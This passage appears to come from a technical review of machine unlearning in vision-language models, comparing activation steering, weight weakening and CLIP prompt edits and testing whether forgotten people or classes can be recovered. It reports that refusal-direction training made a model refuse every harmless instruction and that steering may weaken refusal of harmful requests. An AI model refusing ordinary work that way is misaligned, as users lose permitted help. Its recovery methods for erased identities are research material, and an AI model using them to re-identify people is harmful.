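The vector **a** is a linear detector that gives each question a score, ideally 1 for a question about a forgotten person and 0 for one about a retained person. The score sets how much of **r** to add. The operator can therefore store two vectors per edited layer instead of a square matrix. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, that means storing 8,192 numbers per layer instead of 16.8 million.

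```
fit(F, R, gamma):               # forget and retained activations, as columns
    U = left singular vectors of R, without those
        whose singular values are close to zero
    P = I - U * transpose(U)
    G = P * F
    return inverse(G * transpose(G) + gamma * I) * G * ones

edit(h, a, r, eta):
    return h + eta * (a · h) * r
```

Suppose activations have only three numbers, and those of the retained questions always have a zero in third place. P then keeps only the third number. With one forget question at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and γ = 0.1, the detector is **a** = (0, 0, 1.08), which gives these scores:

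| Question | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forget question used for fitting | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.86 |
| The same question, reworded | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.54 |
| Retained question used for fitting | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Unrelated question | (0.9, 0.3, −0.2) | −0.22 |

The reworded question gets a weaker push towards refusal because its activation is different. The unrelated question gets a small push away from refusal. This could be a safety problem if a harmful request got a strongly negative score, so an operator should check the scores of harmful requests.

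The guarantee for retained questions also has a practical limit. When 5% of the people are forgotten, MLLMU-Bench has 6,650 questions about the others. A 4,096-dimensional activation space may have no direction at right angles to the activations for all of those questions. If there is none, the operator has to treat small singular values as zero, which protects the retained questions only approximately.

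Ding and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't update the model's weights. But it uses gradients to alter the pictures and needs example questions about both forgotten and retained people, so it is zero-shot only in the sense that the model isn't retrained.

### How well the steering worked

Ding and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, forgetting 5% of the people. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in per cent.

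| | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Forget questions | 42.4 → 11.2 | 67.2 → 19.2 |
| Altered forget questions | 40.0 → 25.2 | 68.8 → 38.4 |
| Retained people | 45.2 → 43.5 | 66.2 → 65.9 |
| Celebrities | 47.0 → 45.4 | 78.3 → 78.3 |

The five training methods in the comparison left forget accuracy at 32.8% or higher on LLaVA and 51.2% or higher on Qwen, and all of them had lower retained accuracy than MLLMEraser. The comparison doesn't include prompting with an instruction. Liu and colleagues tested that, but their figures aren't directly comparable because their LLaVA started at a forget accuracy of 51.7% instead of 42.4%. Their instruction lowered forget accuracy by 4.9 points, while MLLMEraser's steering lowered it by 31.2, a difference too large for the starting points to explain.

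The celebrity results are better evidence than the results on retained questions that the steering preserves other knowledge. The retained questions help determine P, which partly explains good results on them, whereas the benchmark excludes celebrities from the unlearning step.

Here too, the forget questions were used to fit the detector, so the altered questions are a harder test. Qwen still answered 38.4% of the altered questions correctly. When Ding and colleagues repeated the LLaVA experiment with 10% of the people, accuracy on the forget questions fell from 43.6% to 2.0%, but accuracy on the altered questions fell only from 41.2% to 27.2%.

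Two variants of the method on Qwen show where the remaining accuracy comes from:

| | Forget | Altered | Retained | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 78.3 |
| Full method | 19.2 | 38.4 | 65.9 | 78.3 |
| Direction computed from text alone | 48.4 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 78.1 |
| Direction added to every input | 15.2 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 4.1 |

Adding the direction to every input reduced accuracy on the altered questions to 7.2%, so the direction is strong enough to block them. With the detector, accuracy was 38.4%, presumably because many altered questions scored too low. A better detector would help more than a better direction. One option is to include reworded questions and new photographs of the same people when fitting the detector, then test it on a further set.

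In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) also warn that the effect of run-time edits in general often depends on the input and may not last across different questions.

Detection would be harder if the model had to forget only some facts about a person. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) studies requests of this kind, such as forgetting someone's date of birth but not their hobbies, though its method trains the weights. Questions about each can come with the same photograph, so a linear detector would have to separate them by their wording alone.

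If the questions have four options, a forget accuracy of 11.2% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The edited model must therefore be refusing or avoiding the right answer, which we would not expect from a model that had never been trained on the person. The pattern is the same in free answers, where LLaVA's ROUGE score on forgotten people fell from 0.632 to 0.106, while the retrained models of Kim and colleagues scored about 0.56. A refusal may be what the operator wants, but consistently refusing to answer questions about 25 particular people also reveals who asked to be forgotten.

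The settings were η = 0.3 and γ = 1 for LLaVA, and η = 0.25 and γ = 0.1 for Qwen. On LLaVA, forgetting grew stronger as η rose from 0.1 to 0.35, with little effect on other answers until the top of that range. Raising γ to 10 made forgetting noticeably weaker. The steering added about one second per ten questions, which Ding and colleagues consider acceptable.

### Weakening vectors in the weights

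Knowledge Vector Weakening, which Kim and colleagues introduced in January 2026, changes the weights instead of the activations, but without gradients.

Each layer of the language model contains a feed-forward block, which earlier research has linked to the storage of facts. The block's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

output = Σ *c*ᵢ(**x**) **v**ᵢ

The input **x** determines the coefficients *c*ᵢ, while the vectors **v**ᵢ are part of the weights. The method shortens vectors whose coefficients are larger on questions about forgotten people than on questions about retained people. It multiplies each vector by exp(−γ max(0, log(*c*_f / *c*_r))), where *c*_f and *c*_r are the vector's average coefficients on the two sets of questions, respectively. This factor equals (*c*_r / *c*_f)^γ when *c*_f is larger, and 1 otherwise.

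```
weaken(model, forget, retain, gamma, layers):
    c_r = average coefficients on retain, at answer tokens
    for each batch in forget:
        c_f = average coefficients on batch, at answer tokens
        for each vector v[i] in the chosen layers:
            if c_f[i] > c_r[i]:
                v[i] = v[i] * (c_r[i] / c_f[i]) ** gamma
```

With γ = 0.02, a vector whose coefficient is twice as large on the forget set keeps 98.6% of its length after one batch. If the ratio stays the same, it keeps 25% after 100 batches. The total effect therefore depends on the number of batches as well as on γ, and halving the batch size roughly doubles the exponent.

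The formula also assumes positive coefficients, but the feed-forward blocks in LLaVA and Qwen can produce negative ones, for which the logarithm may be undefined. A programmer has to choose a fix, such as averaging absolute values, and should test it because it may change which vectors the method weakens.

Kim and colleagues chose the settings on one half of the test data and measured the result on the other, then swapped the halves. Among settings that kept at least 95% of the model's original score on the retained data, they chose the one that made the model forget the most. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's ROUGE scores for the forgotten people in MLLMU-Bench, with one figure for each half.

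| People forgotten | Original | Retrained without them | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.650, 0.611 | 0.556, 0.567 | 0.561, 0.567 |
| 10% | 0.645, 0.615 | 0.525, 0.553 | 0.602, 0.576 |
| 15% | 0.609, 0.622 | 0.502, 0.543 | 0.575, 0.562 |

At 5%, the weakened model came very close to the retrained one. At 10% and 15%, it closed between about a third and three quarters of the gap. Retained scores fell by 4% to 5% throughout, nearly the most the selection rule allows. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained people also matched the retrained score in one half of the 5% test, with a smaller retained loss.

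Results were easier to interpret on CLEAR, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented people, with short answers that are either right or wrong. When Qwen2-VL-2B was made to forget 5% of the people, its accuracy on them fell from 41% and 44% on the two halves to zero, the same as after retraining. Its accuracy on the remaining people rose from 43% to 48%. That gain probably means little, since the retrained models' accuracy on the remaining people ranged from 54% in the 5% test to 32% in the 10% test.

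Without the comparison with retained people, the method reduced accuracy to zero on retained invented people as well as forgotten ones. Accuracy on real faces was still 96%, so a test on celebrities alone would have missed the damage. Averaging the coefficients over all tokens, instead of only those in the answer, left accuracy on forgotten people at 15% to 16% and cut accuracy on retained people to 27%.

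The method needs only forward passes, so its memory use is close to that of ordinary question answering. Kim and colleagues also report that after training-based forgetting, a model tended to name a wrong but similar person, whereas the weakened model described what was visible in the picture.

None of these experiments shows how forgetting changes with model size. MLLMEraser's two models both have about seven billion parameters. Kim and colleagues used a smaller model, but with a different benchmark and metric, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

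### Why steering failed on a text-only model

MLLMEraser's results seem to conflict with those of *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which found that run-time steering could not make the text-only models Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B forget selectively. The researchers added or removed a direction associated with truthfulness, at various strengths, and measured accuracy on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and on MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The steering changed how truthfully the models answered, but accuracy either stayed the same on both tests or fell on both.

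Much of this probably happened because Dang and colleagues applied the direction to every question, with no detector to separate hazardous questions from the rest. When Ding and colleagues did the same on Qwen, accuracy on forgotten and retained people also fell together, even though their direction represented refusal.

Dang and colleagues also trained Zephyr to shift its activations along the truthfulness direction on text about hazardous topics, while keeping its activations on ordinary text unchanged. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 54.9%. A random direction worked about as well, with 25.6% on WMDP and 55.9% on MMLU. The choice of inputs to shift therefore seems to matter more than the choice of direction.

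This doesn't settle the question, because training both limits the shift to certain inputs and changes the weights. A direct test would steer Zephyr at run time with the same truthfulness direction, but only on questions that a detector like MLLMEraser's picks out. If WMDP accuracy then fell while MMLU accuracy held steady, uniform steering would be the explanation.

Any method based on refusal may also make a model refuse harmless requests. After Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a refusal direction, it refused 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. Multiple-choice accuracy can thus stay high even when a model refuses ordinary requests. MLLMU-Bench's questions are mainly about people, so an operator who uses MLLMEraser should also count refusals on everyday tasks, such as describing a street scene or reading a sign.

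## Checking whether the class can still be recovered

A recovery test measures whether someone with more access than an ordinary user can still identify the forgotten class. The weakest tests need only a text box, while the strongest need the model's weights and some labelled pictures. Many outcomes follow from the formulas, so an operator can predict them without an experiment. In this table, "original" means the result unedited CLIP would give.

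| Test | What the tester needs | Erasure or reweighting | Refusal vector | Plain projection or CCUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, encoded again | Free choice of labels | Original | No further recovery | Little or no recovery |
| Synonyms and narrower terms | Free choice of labels | Original | Probably like the original prompt | Depends on the other labels |
| Search by picture | Embeddings | Original | Close to original | Close to original |
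| Linear classifier | Embeddings, labelled pictures | Original | Near chance against all retained pictures together | Original for CCUP, close to it for plain projection |
| Features before the last projection | Weights | Original | Original | Original |
| Brief retraining | Weights, labelled pictures | Unnecessary | Probably easy | Probably easy |

Prompt erasure and prompt reweighting change only the stored rows of **W**, so they fail every test that bypasses those rows.

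No published experiment appears to have tested prompt erasure, prompt reweighting, the refusal vector or CCUP with synonyms or linear classifiers. Most of the measurements below therefore come from methods that train the weights.

### Other words for the same class

Rewording the prompt around the same class name can bring back part of a forgotten class. Kravets and Namboodiri used their Lipschitz method to make CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder forget twelve classes, one at a time. They then replaced the usual prompt with three others, such as "There is evidence of a {class} in the picture". With the usual prompt, about 7% of the original accuracy on the forgotten classes remained. With the new prompts, accuracy on those classes fell from 52.2% to 13.3%, so about 25% of it remained. Kravets and Namboodiri conclude that the forgetting still holds, which is fair for most of the lost accuracy,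 but the forgetting was less complete than the results with the usual prompt suggested.

For the plain projection, a short calculation predicts whether a synonym will work. Let **t** be the forget prompt, **s** a synonym and **a** a retained prompt. After the projection, the lead of the synonym over the retained label is

(**x**·**s** − **x**·**a**) − (**x**·**t**)(**t**·**s** − **t**·**a**)

Suppose a picture of the forgotten class scores 0.26 for **t**, 0.25 for its synonym **s** and 0.20 for **a**, and that **t** has a cosine of 0.95 with **s** and 0.78 with **a**. Projecting out **t** shrinks the synonym's lead over **a** from 0.05 to about 0.006, but the synonym still wins. If there is also a closely related label that scores 0.24 and has a cosine of 0.85 with **t**, the synonym's lead over that label changes from 0.01 to −0.016, so the model assigns the picture to the related label.

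A synonym can therefore fail on a long list of dog breeds but succeed on a list that contains only "car" and "house", so an operator should try both. The calculation needs only the embeddings of a few prompts and pictures, and it also works for words in other languages.

Narrower terms are a fair test of forgetting, because a model that labels a picture "Pekinese" has recognised a dog. Broader terms are harder to judge. A model trained without dogs might still call one an animal, so matching a dog picture to "a photo of an animal" doesn't show that forgetting failed.

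*CLIPErase* tests whether Stable Diffusion can still draw the forgotten content when it uses the edited text encoder. Editing only stored prompts or image embeddings can't change the result, because the text encoder is unchanged.

### Searching by picture

Search engines can use embeddings to find the pictures closest to a user's words or similar to a picture the user uploads. Kravets and Namboodiri tested both kinds of search after forgetting, on a collection drawn from four datasets. The table gives the percentage of the first ten results that showed the right class, averaged over the twelve forgotten classes.

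| Encoder and query | Original | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, text | 58.3 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50, picture | 31.7 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16, text | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| ViT-B/16, picture | 50.0 | 48.3 |

Image search worked as well as it did before unlearning, although the method had retrained layers in both encoders. The averages seem to be based on one query per class, so differences of a point or two aren't meaningful.

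The results for single classes show that text search can also keep working after unlearning. On ResNet-50, classification accuracy for the euphonium, a brass instrument, fell from 78.9% to zero, but searching for its name still returned eight euphoniums in the first ten pictures, down from ten. Classification chooses among several prompts for one picture, while search ranks many pictures by their scores for one prompt. If forgetting lowers the euphonium prompt's score by a similar amount for every picture, the prompt will score below other labels, but pictures of euphoniums will still rank first.

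The results of the picture searches surprised Kravets and Namboodiri, so they ran a control. They searched by picture for eight classes that the original CLIP never labelled correctly, and the first result was right for seven of them. They argue that a model can match shapes and features without associating them with a class's name, and conclude that breaking the link between text and image is enough to forget a class.

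The control supports the first half of that argument, but it supports the conclusion less strongly because CLIP may have seen many pictures of those eight classes in training. The conclusion is also hard to accept for faces. Someone with one photograph of a person can use search by picture to find others, which may be what the person pictured wanted to prevent.

Projections should change these searches only slightly. If two pictures of the forgotten class each score 0.26 for **t**, the plain projection lowers their inner product by 0.26², or 0.068. It lowers the inner product between one of these pictures and an unrelated picture that scores 0.20 by 0.052, so the forgotten class's advantage over the unrelated picture shrinks by only 0.016 before rescaling.

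The refusal vector has a larger effect on average. Once the forget and retained means are equal, and before rescaling, two forget pictures are on average no more similar to each other than a forget picture is to a retained one. But a search returns the nearest pictures, which may be similar for other reasons, such as showing the same person.

### Training a linear classifier on the embeddings

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of labelled images. It doesn't use CLIP's prompts, so it tests whether the class can still be recovered from the embeddings themselves.

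CCUP can't prevent such a probe from working. Its matrix M has an inverse, so for any classifier with weights **u** on the original embeddings, the weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹**u** give the same scores on the edited ones. The final rescaling to length one doesn't change which class scores highest if the classifier has no constant terms. But the new weights may have to be large. With one forgotten class, λ_f = 100 and λ_r = 0, CCUP shrinks the forget direction by a factor of 101. A probe trained with a strong penalty on large weights could miss it, so the test should use a weak penalty.

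The plain projection destroys information, but for one class it removes only one of 512 dimensions. The class means will usually still differ in the other 511, and a probe can use that difference.

Of these edits, only the refusal vector should make a linear probe fail, and only when the probe has to separate the forget class from all retained pictures together. A probe that compares young women with old women may still succeed, and so may a small neural network. Even so, ranking the edits by probe results reverses their ranking by forget accuracy. The refusal vector makes the class harder for a probe to detect but leaves most of the forget accuracy, whereas prompt erasure brings forget accuracy to zero without making the class any harder to detect.

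*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest published experiment, which trained the weights of two models to forget dogs. The models were a small CLIP and MERU, a similar model whose embeddings lie in a curved space. The training pushes pictures of dogs away from their captions. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10's dogs, using the best zero-shot result reported across different strengths of that push.

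| | Zero-shot, original | Zero-shot, after forgetting | Linear probe, after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.4 | 21.2 | 85.2 |
| MERU | 94.6 | 0.0 | 85.5 |

The probe recognised dogs almost as well as the retained classes, on which it scored 89.9% for CLIP and 89.3% for MERU. Pujol Vidal and colleagues explain that the training disrupts the association between pictures and text but leaves the visual features in place. MERU's zero-shot accuracy suggested that it had forgotten dogs completely, but its probe did as well as CLIP's, so zero-shot accuracy did not show whether the visual features remained.

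A successful probe doesn't prove that unlearning failed, because a model that never saw a dog might still separate dogs from cats by features it learned elsewhere. Only a comparison with a model retrained without the class can show how much separation to expect. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this comparison with small image classifiers. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without one class, then measured how similarly different networks arrange the pictures of that class. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two arrangements match.

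Another network trained without the class scored 0.800 against the ten retrained networks, and the original network scored 0.580. The projection from *POUR* brought forget accuracy to zero and kept retained accuracy at 98.4%, but it scored 0.627, only about a fifth of the way from the original network's score to the retrained network's.

### Looking inside the encoder and retraining it

None of these edits changes the image features before CLIP's last projection, even if the operator folds the edit into that projection's matrix. A tester should train a probe on these features if the operator plans to share the model or connect its image encoder to a language model that reads them.

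Brief retraining tests how quickly an edited network relearns the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues trained edited networks on five pictures of that class and counted the epochs, or passes through the data, until accuracy on it reached 90%. The last column gives accuracy on the other classes at that point.

| | Runs that recovered | Epochs | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
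| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most networks that had never seen the class also reached 90%, so recovery alone proves little. The evidence against SSD and POUR-D is that they reached 90% sooner than those networks and with fewer errors on other classes. SCRUB was the fastest, but it had no retained accuracy and had probably just learned to give every picture the forgotten label. After amnesiac unlearning, the class did not return even though the features were far from those of retrained networks, with an alignment of 0.087, so unusual features don't always make a class easy to recover.

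Some evidence from CLIP itself, however, suggests that training the weights can make a class hard to restore. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* removed the classes of seven datasets from CLIP and then tried to teach them again from a few labelled examples. Most of the few-shot methods it tested could not generalise from those examples, although one, SEPRES, did better.

The result is not evidence for prompt edits, because they leave the image embeddings intact. A tester can therefore build a working classifier without retraining, by averaging the embeddings of a few pictures per class and using the averages as the rows of **W**.

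### Asking a generative model in other ways

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues published the widest set of recovery tests for models that write answers. They made Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, forget three of ten celebrities: Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne. They chose people the model already recognised in at least 400 photographs, and used 500 photographs of each. They tested thirteen unlearning methods, all of which change the weights.

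The test questions asked for the person's name, asked for it in different words, or asked whether the picture showed that person. A fourth version added a hint, such as describing Ferguson as "a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams". The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the model still identified the forgotten person, calculated from the published forgetting scores.

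| | Name | Reworded | Yes or no | With hint | Retained people, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 81.1 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 2.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 40.6 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 25.3 | 88.7 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 7.0 | 93.0 | 15.0 | 40.3 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 86.9 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 99.1 |

SLUG is Cai and colleagues' single-layer method. RMU scrambles the language model's activations for the material to be forgotten, while RAZOR and HFRU change the vision encoder. Mmunlearner updates only the parameters that matter more for the people to be forgotten than for other knowledge.

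In the yes-or-no column, the question always seems to name the right person, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. RAZOR's 93.0% could therefore come from recognition or from a tendency to answer "yes". Questions that name the wrong person would distinguish the two. HFRU's result doesn't have this problem, because the model answered "yes" for 99.4% of retained pictures and 4.0% of forgotten ones.

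Hints also raised the score of the original model, which had forgotten nothing, by 12 points. That effect is too small to explain all of RMU's 33-point rise.

Lin and colleagues next retrained each edited model on a share of the forgotten people's pictures, using the original model's answers as targets. One per cent is only about a dozen pictures. The figures are again the percentages of forgotten people the model named correctly.

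| Share of pictures used | None | 1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4.3 | 87.0 | 97.0 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 78.3 | 95.0 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 15.7 | 96.7 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.3 | 45.3 |

The first step is the most informative, since training on a quarter of the pictures might teach the three faces even to a model that had never known them. With a dozen pictures, SLUG's accuracy on the seven retained people also rose, from 21.3% to 82.0%. Pictures of Ferguson, Christie and Osborne can't have taught the model the seven other faces, so SLUG had apparently stopped the model from naming people, and a little training restored that ability.

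Lin and colleagues' full results show Mmunlearner naming 45.3% of the forgotten people after retraining on a quarter of the pictures, though the paper says its forgetting weakens markedly only after retraining on half.

They also retrained the models on PACS pictures, which are unrelated to the celebrities, and report that this did not bring back recognition of the forgotten people. That mostly held with 400 pictures or more, though accuracy on what the models were meant to retain was often falling too. There were exceptions with 200 pictures. After UNDIAL, which lowers the scores of forgotten words in the model's answers, the share of forgotten people the model could name rose from 0.3% to 27.3%. After HFRU, the share of "yes" answers for forgotten people rose from 4.0% to 52.3%. An operator who plans to fine-tune an edited model for another purpose should therefore repeat the recovery tests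 afterwards.

The study excludes methods that act at run time, because they do not edit the model and retraining it would not test them. It therefore does not assess MLLMEraser. In MLLMEraser's own evaluation, Qwen answered 38.4% of altered questions correctly with the method applied.

### Scores that sound like recovery tests

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Mishra and colleagues report an "MIA score" for CCUP, but it has no attack behind it. The formula is

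MIA = (drop in forget accuracy) − (drop in retained accuracy)

On Stanford Dogs with ViT-B/32, this gives 80.38 − 9.88 = 70.50. The score only combines two accuracies from the same table and doesn't use any individual picture's membership.

Mishra and colleagues write that a low score indicates more effective unlearning, but then present CCUP's high scores as proof of its superiority. The formula fits the second reading, in which higher scores are better. Prompt erasure would then get the best score, beating CCUP with at least 80.38 on Stanford Dogs, because it removes all accuracy on the forgotten classes and can't reduce accuracy on the retained ones. Yet anyone can undo prompt erasure by typing the breed's name.

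Real membership attacks can mislead too. In the experiments of Yong and colleagues, networks trained without the class had a membership score of 26.3%, while amnesiac unlearning scored 4.2% and SSD 4.9%. The usual rule that lower is better would rank both methods above actual retraining, even though an attacker may be able to infer from such low scores that the network has unlearned something. The target should therefore be the retrained network's score.

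A proper membership test requires examples known to have been in the training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can run one on the company's CLIP. The test would be possible on a CLIP trained on one of the open LAION collections.

### Does suppressing an output count as deletion?

Prompt erasure is suppression in Bogen and colleagues' terms. CCUP is too, because its matrix has an exact inverse, yet Mishra and colleagues list compliance with the European right to be forgotten as a use for it.

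The case for accepting suppression is strongest when the operator controls all access. For example, a photo service might run CLIP on its own servers, return labels from a fixed list and never release embeddings or weights. An outsider then couldn't run any of the six tests. The argument is that a service harms people through what it reveals, and this one reveals no more than it would if the information were gone. Retraining CLIP for each request would take thousands of processor-days, so a stricter rule might in practice leave everyone without a remedy. Removal doesn't guarantee a better outcome either, as Bogen and colleagues' example of Mickey Mouse shows. Someone who mainly wants the service to stop naming them may benefit more from a blocked label than from a retrained model.

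A deletion request is addressed to the operator, the only party that still has full access. A shop that hides a customer's record from its website but keeps it in the database has not deleted it. Lawyers still dispute whether model weights contain personal data in this sense. If the weights do, blocking a label leaves the data in the model.

Restrictions on access can also stop working. An employee could restore the row, a thief could copy the weights, or the company could add a search for similar photographs. That search would use the unedited image embeddings, so a single picture of the person would bring up the rest. The person who made the request could not check for any of this, because outsiders cannot tell a blocked label from a forgotten one.

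The reply hardly matters for a label such as "toy poodle", since no one has a right to its deletion, but it seems the stronger argument when the class is a person's face. An operator who has only erased a prompt can truthfully say that the service no longer applies that label, but shouldn't call this deleting the person's data. The operator probably also holds the person's photographs and the embeddings stored for search, which are much easier to delete than anything in the weights. Editing CLIP doesn't remove them, and deleting them doesn't require an unlearning method.
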